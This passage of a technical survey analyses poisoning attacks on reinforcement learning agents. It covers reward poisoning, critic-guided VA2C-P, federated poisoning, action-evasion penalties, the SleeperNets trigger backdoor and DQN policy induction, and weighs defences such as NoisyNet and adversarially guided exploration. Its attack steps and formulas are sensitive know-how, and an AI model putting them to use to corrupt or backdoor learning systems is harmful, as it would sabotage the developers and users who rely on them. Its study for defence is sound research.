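An attacker may also be limited in how much it can change rewards in total. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls a task attackable if an attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in nearly all episodes while the total change to rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average change per episode then falls towards zero. The learner can be any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average shortfall against the best policy vanishes over time.

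An attacker can limit how much it has to falsify by changing only the rewards for non-target actions, which the agent takes less and less often as it comes to prefer the target actions. This attack works only if some set of false rewards for non-target actions makes every target action strictly better than its alternatives.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into an exact test for linear MDPs, tasks in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The test is a convex quadratic programme, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. It finds the largest gap by which the target actions can beat all others in the states that the target policy visits. The task is attackable if and only if that gap is positive.

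Shared features can make a task safe from false rewards. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a low, a medium and a high dose of a drug, and predicts the reward as a straight line in the dose. A straight line can't have its highest point only in the middle, so no false rewards can make the medium dose look strictly best. If the agent kept a separate value for each dose, the attacker could lower the rewards for the other two. The safety result therefore applies only to suitable learners. The paper proves a task safe by showing that an attack with little total reward corruption fails against LSVI-UCB, but doesn't show that it fails against every learner. LSVI-UCB is a standard algorithm that fits linear value estimates and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

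In a table, where no features are shared, if each reward can change by at most Δ, the gap equals 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), which is positive exactly when Δ exceeds Δ₃, the threshold from 2020. This is consistent with the successful attacks below Δ₃, because Zhang and colleagues count the steps the agent spends off the target policy, not how much the attacker changes. An attacker with no limit on the total change can keep falsifying rewards forever.

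The exact test assumes that the attacker knows the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack for an attacker who must learn the environment, with a total cost that grows roughly as T^0.75 over T episodes. This guarantee needs further assumptions about the learner and the states it visits. If the two-stage method finds no attack, the task may still be attackable in another way.

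They tried the test on three simulated control tasks, none of which is truly linear. The attacker aimed to make a two-legged robot run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill and a pendulum stay at 90 degrees. A neural network first learned linear features for each task. Because training is random, different runs on the same task produced different features, and the test classed some as attackable and others as safe. For each task, they collected 100 attackable and 100 safe sets of features and ran the attack for up to 20,000 episodes.

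| Task | Classed as attackable: attack reached its goal | Classed as safe: attack missed its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (robot) | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted most outcomes correctly, but the attacker still reached its goal in 7% to 12% of the cases classed as safe. These results apply to the learned linear versions of the tasks, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original environments. The same task could fall into either class depending on the features the agent uses, so a developer can't call a task safe without specifying those features.

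## Poisoning policy-gradient learners with the attacker's own critic

The adaptive attacker of Zhang and colleagues knows the whole environment and attacks Q-learning. Most deep RL agents train in environments that nobody can model completely, and many use policy-gradient methods such as PPO. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) presents an attack designed for these conditions, called VA2C-P (vulnerability-aware adversarial critic poisoning). The attacker starts with no knowledge of the environment and can't act in it, but it observes the victim's experience and trains its own critic on it.

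In each round of training, the attacker reads the new batch of experience and may alter it before the learner updates its policy. In a product recommender, for example, the reward might be a click, and the attacker could hide a real click or invent one. VA2C-P can also alter the recorded states or actions, but rewards are the simplest case.

The attacker may alter at most C of the K batches in a training run, and the root-mean-square change to the rewards in each batch may not exceed ε. With ε = 1, it can change every reward in a batch by 1, or one reward in a hundred by 10.

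### Choosing which updates to poison

An attacker with few batches to spend should use them when the policy is easiest to move. Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest ε with which some alteration can change the resulting policy by more than a chosen amount δ in at least one state. They prove that an alteration below this radius lowers the expected return by at most

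4δ²γA/(1 − γ)² + 2δA/(1 − γ),

where A is the largest advantage of any action (this form slightly loosens the second term). With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 6, in a task where a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 100.

The proof works in one direction only. A small change in the policy guarantees a small loss, but a large change might do little harm. The attacker nevertheless uses the size of the change as its guide, and does the following in each round:

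1. It updates its own critic with the unaltered batch.
2. It searches for the most damaging alteration within ε.
3. It simulates the learner's update on the clean batch and on the altered one, and measures how much the two resulting policies differ.
4. It sends the altered batch if this difference ranks high enough among those it has measured so far.

The required rank depends on the remaining budget. Suppose the attacker may poison 300 of 1,000 batches and has used 150 by round 400. It can poison 150 of the remaining 600, so it attacks if the difference ranks in the top quarter.

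The attacker needs the learner's policy to simulate an update. A white-box attacker copies the policy, while a black-box attacker trains an imitation of it on the data it sends to the learner. The imitation works only if the attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses.

In two attacks from 2026, the attacker decides when to give false rewards using signals that take less computation. The attack in *When Critics Disagree* uses the gap between soft actor-critic's two Q-networks. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, a paper on wireless control, describes an attacker who waits until the estimated Q-value passes a threshold, then flips the sign of the reward or scales it down. This penalises the agent just as it starts to do well. But if the estimate comes from the learner's own network, the false rewards will lower it and may stop the attack while the agent still performs well. An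 estimate trained on true rewards would avoid this problem.

### Choosing the false rewards

To lower the return, the attacker has to know which actions are bad in the long run. An action with a poor immediate reward may lead to a very good state, and an attacker who encouraged that action would help the learner. VA2C-P therefore scores a possible new policy π̌ by the batch average of

[π̌(a|s)/π(a|s)] × (G − Ṽ(s)),

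where π is the current policy, G is the discounted sum of true rewards that followed the action, and Ṽ is the attacker's critic. The score falls when the new policy gives more probability to actions that did worse than the critic predicted. The attacker looks for the false rewards that will make the learner's own update produce the lowest score.

For PPO, the attacker finds the reward changes by trial. It changes one reward slightly, simulates the learner's update and records the effect on the score. After doing this for every reward in the batch, it adjusts all the rewards in the direction that lowers the score, and scales the change back if it exceeds ε. It repeats this until the score stops falling. The search considers only the next update, because the experience for later updates has not been collected yet.

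The attacker's critic and the learner's critic receive the same states and actions but different rewards. In the coin-tosser example, suppose the attacker has been replacing the reward of 10 in state B with 2 for long enough that both critics have converged.

| | V(A) | V(B) | Advantage of short | Advantage of long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's critic, trained on false rewards | 2.9 | 2 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
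| Attacker's critic, trained on true rewards | 6.5 | 10 | −2.5 | +2.5 |

The learner's critic fits its data perfectly, with an average TD error of zero, as in the contaminated Q-learning that Maity and Mitra analysed. But the data describe a task in which short really is better.

If the attacker relied on the learner's critic, it could misdirect its own attack. Suppose the agent goes short and gets a true return of 4. This is above the learner's V(A) of 2.9, so the attacker would treat the action as good and discourage it. But the correct V(A) is 6.5, which makes the action a bad one that the attacker should encourage.

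VA2C-P's score uses the attacker's critic, Ṽ, only as a baseline, so an error in Ṽ would average out over enough samples. The attacker rarely has enough, because it must act before each update. In the PPO experiments, each batch was a single episode.

### Results against four learners

Sun and colleagues attacked PPO, A2C, ACKTR and vanilla policy gradient (VPG). ACKTR is related to A2C and limits the size of its policy updates, while VPG is a simple method with no critic. They tested the attacks on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole; LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft; and the simulated robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. Each learner made about 1,000 updates, and the results are averages over ten runs.

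The researchers compared VA2C-P with two simpler attacks. The first changed rewards in a random direction, and the second used the attacker's critic to design false rewards. Both targeted randomly chosen batches.

The critic-guided attack lowered returns much more than random changes did, and choosing which batches to attack by their vulnerability lowered them further in almost every case. Random changes often had little effect and sometimes improved learning. The black-box version was weaker than the white-box version but still effective. The paper plots the returns without listing them and tests no defence, so we can't calculate how much of the lost return a defence would recover.

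VPG has no critic to corrupt, but it also lost return under the attack, so false rewards can mislead an actor directly. In the other three learners, they also corrupt the critic. The attacker doesn't always need its own critic. To teach a particular target policy, it can measure the distance to that policy without knowing any values. VA2C-P taught agents to keep choosing "right" in CartPole and LunarLander this way.

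### A private critic and a public one

In federated learning, an attacker may have to submit a critic as well as use one. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies agents that train on copies of the same task. In each round, the agents train locally and send their actors and critics to a server, which averages them and sends the averaged versions back to all the agents. The attacker controls one agent and can falsify that agent's rewards.

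The corrupted agent keeps two critics:

- The private critic learns from true rewards. The agent never submits it and carries it over from one round to the next.
- The public critic starts each round as a copy of the server's critic, learns from false rewards, and goes back to the server with the corrupted actor.

The attacker computes the actor's objective J from the true rewards and the private critic. It then replaces the rewards r with

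r − ε ∇J/‖∇J‖,

where ∇J is the direction in which changing the rewards would raise J fastest. The false rewards therefore lie a distance ε away in the opposite direction. This limit is much tighter than the one in VA2C-P, because it applies to the whole sequence of rewards. If the attacker spreads a change of length 1 evenly over 300 steps, each reward moves by only 0.06.

Averaging dilutes the attacker's public critic. If four agents stored their values in tables, and the attacker submitted 2 for V(B) while the other three submitted 10, the average would be 8. The honest agents would start the next round at 8, and their true rewards would move the value back towards 10, so the attacker has to keep submitting false values to maintain the error.

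The main tests ran for 200 rounds with ε = 1. With PPO, one attacker among three or four agents lowered the shared policy's return well below that of a clean system, while random reductions in reward had little effect. According to the formulas as written, the random reductions usually changed the rewards more in total than the attack did, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size. Against VPG, the attack succeeded in systems of up to three or four agents, depending on the task. With ε = 100, one attacker could disrupt a system of at least 100 agents.

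Ma and colleagues also tested a PPO attacker with a single critic. The attacker trained this critic on the false rewards, used it to guide the attack and sent it to the server. The version with two critics did more damage, which supports the attacker keeping an accurate critic private, although the paper shows the comparison only in a plot.

The attack provably lowers the system's objective when ε is small enough, but the proof covers only one poisoned round with a single local update per agent. It also requires that the false rewards push the shared policy in a harmful direction, which isn't guaranteed in general.

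### Weighting agents by their test rewards

Ma and colleagues propose a defence in which the server weights agents by reward, instead of equally, when it averages. The server runs each submitted policy in the environment and divides its average reward by the sum of all agents' average rewards to get that agent's weight. If two agents score 100 and 50, their weights are two-thirds and one-third.

In tests on two-agent VPG systems with ε = 1 and ten episodes per policy, the defence improved the poisoned systems' returns but left a significant gap to clean training, and HalfCheetah remained vulnerable. The results are again only plotted, so the recovered share can't be calculated precisely, though it was clearly below 1.

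The weighting rule, as defined, also assumes positive rewards. If an honest policy scores −100 and a corrupted one −300, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the worse policy gets more influence. Returns can be negative in LunarLander, for example.

The other problem is that the server tests only the actor, then gives the critic the same weight. An attacker could submit a good actor with a false critic and keep its full influence over the shared values. The experiments couldn't reveal this weakness because VPG has no critic. Robust averaging of the critics might help, particularly because all the agents share one task, but Ma and colleagues did not test it.

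### Attacking without a critic

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that an attacker can do severe damage without estimating any values. Their attacker knows only which states and actions are possible, not how the environment behaves or which algorithm the learner uses. It changes each reward as it arrives, without holding back a batch.

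Before training, the attacker chooses a random policy. The action-evasion attack subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent's action is close to the random policy's. In a maze where some junctions have only one correct turn, the attack may penalise a turn the agent needs. The action-inducing attack instead penalises actions that are far from the random policy's. It suits tasks with many good routes, where penalising one action would do little harm.

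Both attacks give the agent a consistent but false task. As in the attack Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues studied, the attacker needs to intervene less as the agent learns to avoid the penalised actions.

Xu and colleagues tested two variants of DQN on four tasks with discrete actions, and PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG (the method on which TD3 builds) on four simulated robots. The attacks usually lowered performance substantially but failed in some cases, including against one DQN variant in LunarLander. For Hopper, where each penalty was 25, the table gives the return of the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, SAC earned 3,496 and TD3 3,502.

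| Steps the attacker could corrupt | SAC, random steps | SAC, action evasion | SAC, action inducing | TD3, random steps | TD3, action evasion | TD3, action inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

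Action evasion cut both learners' returns by more than 98% when it corrupted 2% of steps. The results varied widely between runs, which may explain why the action-inducing attack did less damage at 2% than at 1%.

Reversing the sign of every reward is an inefficient use of a limited attack budget. The learner can't avoid the false rewards by changing its behaviour, so the attacker must intervene at every step. With a limit of 1%, the budget runs out after 6,000 of the 600,000 steps, and the remaining rewards are unaltered. Under this attack, SAC still reached 3,521 in Hopper and TD3 reached 3,157. Xu and colleagues warn that a defence can look effective only because its designers tested it against an attack this weak.

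### What knowledge of the values adds

Xu and colleagues also compared action evasion with the black-box version of VA2C-P. They used Sun and colleagues' code and limits, with PPO as the learner and Swimmer, another simulated robot, as the task. The figures are average returns over all of training.

| Attack | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| VA2C-P | 25.49 |
| Action evasion with a random policy | 14.75 |
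| Action evasion with a moderately good policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion with an expert policy | −2.16 |

VA2C-P reduced the return by 15%, while action evasion with a random policy reduced it by 51%. VA2C-P also took 52 times as long to compute, at about two hours compared with just over two minutes. Its effect is small given that ε was 1 and the unattacked agent earned only about 0.03 per step.

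The designers of the rival attack ran this test on only one task, Swimmer, with a PPO implementation that learned it poorly. Even so, the result shows that an attacker's critic doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. One likely reason is that action evasion penalises the same actions throughout training, so its effects accumulate, while VA2C-P computes new false rewards for each update and may undo some of its earlier effects.

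The last two rows of the table show that knowing which actions are good can still help an attacker a great deal. An attacker with an expert policy penalises the actions the agent most needs. VA2C-P's critic provides less useful information because it predicts returns under the learner's current policy, which is poor early in training and may never have tried the best actions. But to use an expert policy, the attacker must already have solved the task or obtained a good policy from someone who has.

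A critic is more useful when the attacker can poison only a few updates and has no good policy to copy. The attacker can use the critic to evaluate the agent's actions from intercepted data, and the federated results suggest that this works even when the total change to the rewards is small.

### Limiting the penalties

For the black-box attacks, Xu and colleagues set the size of each penalty above the normal range of average rewards per step, because smaller changes might have no effect. A learner that knows the range of genuine rewards could therefore weaken these attacks by clipping rewards to that range. In MountainCar, for example, every genuine reward is −1 and the attacker subtracts 2.5, so clipping would remove the change. The paper doesn't test this defence. Clipping would be less effective against the federated attack, whose changes can be small enough to stay within the normal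 range.

Xu and colleagues suggest a defence based on exploration. If the agent allowed for possible corruption when judging how uncertain each value estimate is, it would try underrated actions more often and collect more genuine rewards. Others have used this idea for learners that store values in tables, but Xu and colleagues leave its use in deep learning to future work.

### Preserving the values of ordinary states

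An attacker can also use predicted values to plant a backdoor without disrupting ordinary learning. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) trains the agent to take a chosen action whenever it sees a trigger. After each episode, the attacker adds the trigger to a few recorded states and gives a reward of +c for the chosen action or −c for any other. These fixed rewards alone can fail, because another action may lead to future rewards worth over 2c more. The attacker therefore estimates the next state's value from the rest of the episode and subtracts the discounted estimate from the false reward. This cancels the learner's own prediction of future reward, leaving only +c or −c. A matching change to the previous reward keeps the trigger from altering the values of ordinary states. In six tasks with PPO, the backdoor worked every time, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal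 return. Monitoring returns would probably miss this attack, but Rathbun and colleagues note that cancelling a large future value requires a large false reward, which a check for outliers might catch.

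## Altered observations in a deep Q-network's training data

An attacker can corrupt the values that a deep Q-network (DQN) agent learns without changing any rewards, because the agent computes its learning targets from its observations. Altering a trained agent's observations misleads it only while the alterations continue, but during training the agent also learns from the altered observations. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, use this to make an agent learn a policy the attacker chooses.

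### False next states

DQN's learning target depends on the target network's values for the next state. The attacker intercepts that state and changes it slightly before the agent receives it. In a video game, for example, the attacker can change pixels but not the score. The attacker chooses a change that makes the target network assign its highest value to the action the attacker wants.

The altered picture affects two transitions. It is the next state of the first, where it changes the learning target, and the current state of the second, where it leads the agent to take the attacker's action unless the agent happens to explore at random. Both transitions go into the replay memory. The memory stores the altered picture rather than the target, so the learner computes a new false target every time it draws the first transition.

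Suppose an agent playing Pong values "up" at 0.6, "stand" at 0.5 and "down" at 0.4 in the true next state, and the attacker wants it to choose "down". With no reward at this step and γ = 0.99, the correct target is 0.594. If the alteration raises "down" to 0.9, the target becomes 0.891 and the previous action looks better than it was. If the alteration lowers the other two values to 0.3, the target becomes 0.396 and the previous action looks worse. Both alterations make the agent choose "down", but the attacker doesn't control the error that bootstrapping passes back to the earlier state.

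The attack relies on neural networks' tendency to change their output sharply after tiny changes to their input. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this with attacks that use false rewards, which exploit how the agent explores.

### A substitute for the victim's network

To design the alterations directly, the attacker would need the parameters of the victim's target network. Behzadan and Munir avoid this by training a substitute. Before the victim starts learning, the attacker trains one DQN on its own reward function, which gives it the policy it wants to impose. It also creates a second, untrained DQN to imitate the victim. At each step of the victim's training, the attacker then does the following:

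1. It observes the state, the victim's action, the reward and the next state.
2. It looks up the action its own policy would take in the next state.
3. It finds a small change that makes the substitute's target network prefer that action.
4. It trains the substitute on the altered transition and passes the altered state to the victim.

The attacker has to know the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the victim updates its target network, but not the victim's exact architecture.

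This works because an alteration that fools one network often fools another trained for the same task. To measure how often, Behzadan and Munir took 100 observations from the victim's memory at several points in training and altered them with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel slightly, while the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) changes the most influential pixels. JSMA always changed the network's preferred action. More than 70% of the alterations from either method also affected a second network. That network had a similar architecture and had learned from the same memory, which probably made the transfer easier.

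### The Pong experiment

In the main experiment, the attacker's reward was the opposite of the game score, so its policy was to lose. The attacker used JSMA to alter every observation. Without an attack, the agent needed about 1.5 million steps to win 51% of its games, and it won more than 80% after two weeks of training. The attacked agent's reward soon fell below the unattacked agent's, and the attacked agent kept losing for the rest of the experiment. This result comes from a single plot for one game.

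The plot can't show how much of the damage was in the learned values, because an agent with perfect values would also lose if an attacker altered every observation. Separating the two effects requires testing the agent on clean observations after the attack.

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) altered the observations that agents trained on in Breakout and Pong. The attacker knew the network's current weights and tried to cause any wrong action, not a particular one. The attack changed pixels by at most 0.004, about one brightness level in 255, and started when the agent was close to its best performance. Agents that had trained with 80% or 100% of their observations altered still played badly on clean ones. This is the best evidence that altered observations can corrupt the values the network learns.

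### Recovery when the attack is partial

Agents in the same experiment recovered when the attacker altered 20% or 40% of observations. Their returns fell almost steadily to a minimum, then rose while the attack continued. On clean observations, they played nearly as well as agents that had never been attacked. When the attacker altered 80% or 100% of observations, no agent recovered before the experiment ended.

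In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) argue that the replay memory holds both clean and altered experiences for any state, and that the altered ones bias the expected TD error. In their account, this bias shrinks only if the learner becomes increasingly likely to draw a clean experience. For an attacker with no particular target action and a learner that samples its memory uniformly, they reduce this to the condition that, in every state, the probability of drawing a clean experience must exceed the probability of an attack. They interpret this as requiring an attack rate below one half.

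In their experiment on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, performance also recovered at rates of 20% and 40% but not at 80% or 100%. At the two higher rates, it briefly peaked after the attack began, then collapsed once new experiences had replaced all 50,000 in the memory. Neither study tried a rate between 40% and 80%, so the boundary could lie anywhere in that range.

### Problems with the one-half condition

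Behzadan and Hsu's derivation has a gap because it starts from a condition that doesn't hold at any constant attack rate. The condition requires the share of clean experiences to keep growing, but under a constant rate that share falls as the memory fills with new data, then levels off.

The boundary also need not be one half. A network trained on squared error learns the average of its targets, so a minority of altered experiences can change what it learns a great deal. Suppose the best action has a target of 10 in clean experiences and 2 in altered ones, and the next best action is worth 8. At an attack rate of 20%, the network learns a value of 8.4 for the best action, and the agent still chooses it. Above 25%, the learned value falls below 8 and the agent chooses wrongly. If the altered target were 9, the agent would choose correctly even at 100%. The boundary depends on the size of the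 error and the margin between actions, as it does for false rewards.

Other assumptions also matter:

- **Uniform sampling.** Many learners use prioritised replay, which draws experiences with large TD errors more often. Altered experiences may be over-represented in their batches. The settings that Behzadan and Hsu list for CartPole include prioritised replay.
- **An even spread of attacks.** The condition applies to each state separately. An attacker who alters 10% of all observations can still alter every observation of one crucial state. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that altering frames only when the predicted value was high did far more damage than altering every tenth frame, with a similar number of alterations. They attacked an agent that had finished learning, so this only suggests what would happen in training.
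- **An untargeted attacker.** The policy induction attack has a target action in every state, so the simple condition doesn't cover it.

Clean experiences may not be the whole reason for recovery either. The agents that recovered in Breakout and Pong also coped better than ordinary agents when the attacker later altered every observation. This extra resistance would be surprising if clean experiences had merely outweighed the altered ones. The network more likely learned to give an altered picture the same values as the original, which it can do because the rewards are genuine. Behzadan and Munir similarly suggest that recovery starts once the memory contains enough altered experiences for the training batches to represent them. On this account, altered data helps the agent recover, whereas in Behzadan and Hsu's argument it only does harm.

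### An independent test with labelled interference

In *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021) trained DQN agents on CartPole while interfering with a fixed share of observations. They used four kinds of interference: random noise, FGSM alterations, blacked-out observations and frozen frames. The table gives returns averaged over all four kinds, with agents stopping at a target score of 195. It also gives results for their defence, the causal inference Q-network (CIQ), including its recovered share, which is calculated from the returns.

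| Observations affected | DQN | Double DQN | CIQ | Recovered share of CIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 195.1 | 195.1 | 195.1 | n/a |
| 10% | 115.0 | 123.4 | 195.1 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 68.9 | 73.2 | 195.1 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 32.3 | 59.4 | 195.0 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 22.8 | 28.1 | 168.2 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 19.1 | 22.8 | 113.1 | 0.53 |

Ordinary DQN lost 41% of its return when 10% of observations were altered, so keeping the rate below one half did not protect it. This result is only loosely comparable with the earlier experiments, because Yang and colleagues interfered from the start of training and stopped after 400 episodes, which may have been too soon for DQN to recover. Black-outs also remove information that tiny pixel changes preserve. Each input also combined four consecutive observations, so when 20% of observations were altered, about 59% of inputs contained at least one altered observation.

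CIQ trains on observations labelled as clean or affected. During training, the true label determines which of two sets of output layers computes the Q-values. Part of the network also learns to predict the label, and the agent uses this prediction after training. Developers can supply the labels when they add the interference in a simulator, but a real attacker won't provide them. Without the labels, CIQ scored 135.1 at a rate of 20%, a recovered share of about 0.52. CIQ therefore prepares an agent for later interference better than it protects an agent whose training is under attack.

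### Exploring the actions an attacker would choose

Training on altered observations makes an agent more resistant, but it is slow if the alterations fall on all states equally, because many states hardly matter. Behzadan and Hsu propose adversarially guided exploration (AGE) as a faster alternative. A standard DQN agent explores by taking a uniformly random action with probability ε, which shrinks during training. AGE chooses the exploratory action a in state s with probability

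ζ(s, a) = exp[(max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a))/ε] / Σ exp[(max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, b))/ε],

where the sum runs over all actions b. The worse an action looks, the more often the agent tries it. In the two-step example, long is worth 9 and short is worth 4. Even at ε = 1, the highest possible value, an exploring agent picks short more than 99% of the time, and the preference grows stronger as ε shrinks. The agent therefore gets practice in the situations an attacker would force it into.

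Behzadan and Hsu tested AGE only on CartPole, where the agent learned more steadily than one with standard exploration. They then trained a second DQN to attack each trained agent, with a penalty of 1 for every alteration. After the same amount of training, the attacker reduced the AGE agent's return by less than the standard agent's, and needed more alterations to do so. It settled on a strategy against the standard agent by about 90,000 steps, but still hadn't against the AGE agent after 100,000.

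They also report that AGE needed far fewer samples than ordinary training did when attacked at rates of 20% and 40%. This evidence is weak because they describe no attack during AGE's training, so it compares normal learning with recovery from an attack. The abstract mentions a comparison with noise in the network's parameters, but the paper contains no such results.

AGE might still help an agent under attack. If an attacker makes a good action look bad, standard exploration rarely tries that action, while AGE tries it more often than any other and so collects genuine rewards for it. This follows from AGE's formula, but nobody seems to have tested it.

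### Noise in the network's parameters

*Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) introduced NoisyNet to improve exploration, not security. Each noisy weight has the form μ + σε, where ε is freshly sampled random noise with a mean of zero, and the network learns μ and σ. The changing weights vary the agent's behaviour, so the agent no longer needs separate random actions to explore.

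The noise also makes the victim harder to imitate. Suppose the attacker's substitute values the best action 1 point above a bad one, so an alteration that raises the bad action's value by 1.2 reverses their order. If noise spreads the victim's margin evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the same alteration fails in three draws out of ten. An attacker could respond with larger changes, or with changes designed to work across many draws.

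*Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) tests the defence against the policy induction attack in three Atari games. This time the attacker used FGSM and started when the agent was close to its best performance. Standard DQN agents got steadily worse in all three games. NoisyNet agents lost much less performance, and in Assault they were almost unaffected. The paper gives these results only as plots, so the share of lost performance recovered can't be calculated. It doesn't test an attacker who accounts for the noise.

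The advantage depends on keeping the weights secret. In the earlier experiments on Breakout and Pong, where the attacker knew them, NoisyNet agents fell further than standard agents at attack rates of 20% and 40%, though they began to recover sooner.

An independent check by Yang and colleagues had mixed results. They gave both NoisyNet and a standard DQN the output of a classifier that detects interference.

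| Task (target score) | DQN with classifier | NoisyNet with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (195) | 140.5 | 158.6 |
| Banana Collector (12) | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander (200) | −78.3 | 50.1 |
| CartPole from pixels (195) | 120.2 | 100.1 |

NoisyNet did better in two tasks and worse in two others. But this interference didn't come from a substitute network, so the test provides little evidence about whether the defence achieves its main purpose.

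### Newer algorithms

The evidence for the policy induction attack comes from DQN agents in four Atari-style games, all tested by the same two researchers. Wu and colleagues report that observation attacks designed for DQN also work on A2C and PPO policies in strategy games. Their result concerns the actions those policies take, so it doesn't show that the policy induction attack corrupts what they learn.

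Behzadan and Munir's survey describes the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy, a defence against a different attack on PPO agents during training. A master agent switches between several sub-policies and monitors the advantage, because an altered observation tends to produce rewards that differ from what the agent expected. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to show the agent a false state whose expected reward is as low as the reward the agent actually receives. PPO agents with this defence coped better with intermittent attacks than those without it.

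Results for DQN may not apply to PPO, which discards each batch after a few passes. Once an attack stops, PPO soon trains only on clean data, while the CartPole agent could keep drawing altered experiences from its replay memory for another 50,000 steps. Soft actor-critic and TD3 are closer to DQN because both use a replay memory and target networks. Neither appears to have been tested against a policy induction attack.

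## Observation attacks on trained agents and how they differ

Behzadan and Munir noted in 2017 that most work building on their attack had turned to trained agents. In these attacks, the attacker alters what the agent sees so that it takes a bad action, but what the agent has learned doesn't change. Many use a critic to guide the attacker, which makes them look like attacks on the critic itself.

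### The standard attack on a fixed policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalise the attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step, the attacker replaces the agent's observation of the true state s with a false observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all observations whose readings each differ from the true ones by at most ε. The agent chooses its action from ŝ, but the reward and next state depend on that action and the true state s.

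An agent that has learned correct values is still vulnerable to observation attacks. In a three-state example, the attacker always shows the agent a different state from the one it is in, and the policy that would be optimal without an attack earns no reward. A policy that acts at random still earns rewards, because its choices don't depend on what it sees. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that, under the strongest observation attack, there may be no policy that is best in every state.

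An early test, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), altered the images seen by agents playing four Atari games. Agents trained with DQN, A3C (an actor-critic method closely related to A2C) and TRPO (a predecessor of PPO) were all vulnerable, though the A3C and TRPO agents seemed more resistant. An attacker who only pushes the agent away from its preferred action doesn't know which other action would harm it most, but can get that information from a critic.

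### Finding the worst action

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses a critic in a simple way. The attacker tries several random alterations and keeps the one with the lowest value estimate. Later versions follow the critic's gradient instead. In the form that Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend, the attacker starts from the true state s₀ and repeats the step

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − η ∇Q(s₀, π(sₖ)),

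while keeping the result within B(s₀). Here η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to sₖ. This searches for an observation that makes the policy π choose the action with the lowest value in the true state, where the action will take effect. The 2017 version evaluated the action in the altered state instead, and the corrected form was more successful.

PPO's critic predicts only V, so some attackers have looked for the false observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). But V(ŝ) is the value of really being in ŝ, and the agent is still in the true state s₀. Suppose that in s₀, turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 2. One false observation has a predicted value of 1, but the policy turns left there. Another has a predicted value of 9, but the policy turns right. An attacker who minimises V(ŝ) picks the first observation and does no harm. One who minimises Q(s₀, π(ŝ))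 picks the second, which makes the agent turn right and lowers its expected return by 8.

Robust Sarsa solves this problem by training a new critic for the attacker. The attacker watches the fixed policy act and learns its Q-values with Sarsa, a TD method whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. The training loss also penalises large changes in predicted value when an action changes only slightly. Without this penalty, the attacker might follow the gradient towards an action that gets a very low value from the critic but is harmless in reality.

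The table gives the average returns of trained PPO agents on three simulated robots.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random alterations | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Lowest V(ŝ), using PPO's own critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Largest change in the policy's action, no critic | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

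In Walker, minimising V(ŝ) did less damage than random alterations, while Robust Sarsa cut the return by 80%. In Humanoid, an attack that used no critic did nearly as well as Robust Sarsa.

These attackers need accurate value estimates, as does the attacker in VA2C-P, who trains a private critic on true rewards. An attack that relies on the victim's own critic fails if that critic is poor, so corrupting the critic would hinder the attack.

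### Choosing when to attack

An attacker can also use a critic to judge when an alteration will do the most damage. Kos and Song's timed attack, which did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, targeted an A3C agent playing Pong. They altered a frame only if the critic's prediction for it exceeded 1.4, which they took as a sign that the agent was close to scoring. They designed the alterations using the policy's output, so the critic affected only the timing.

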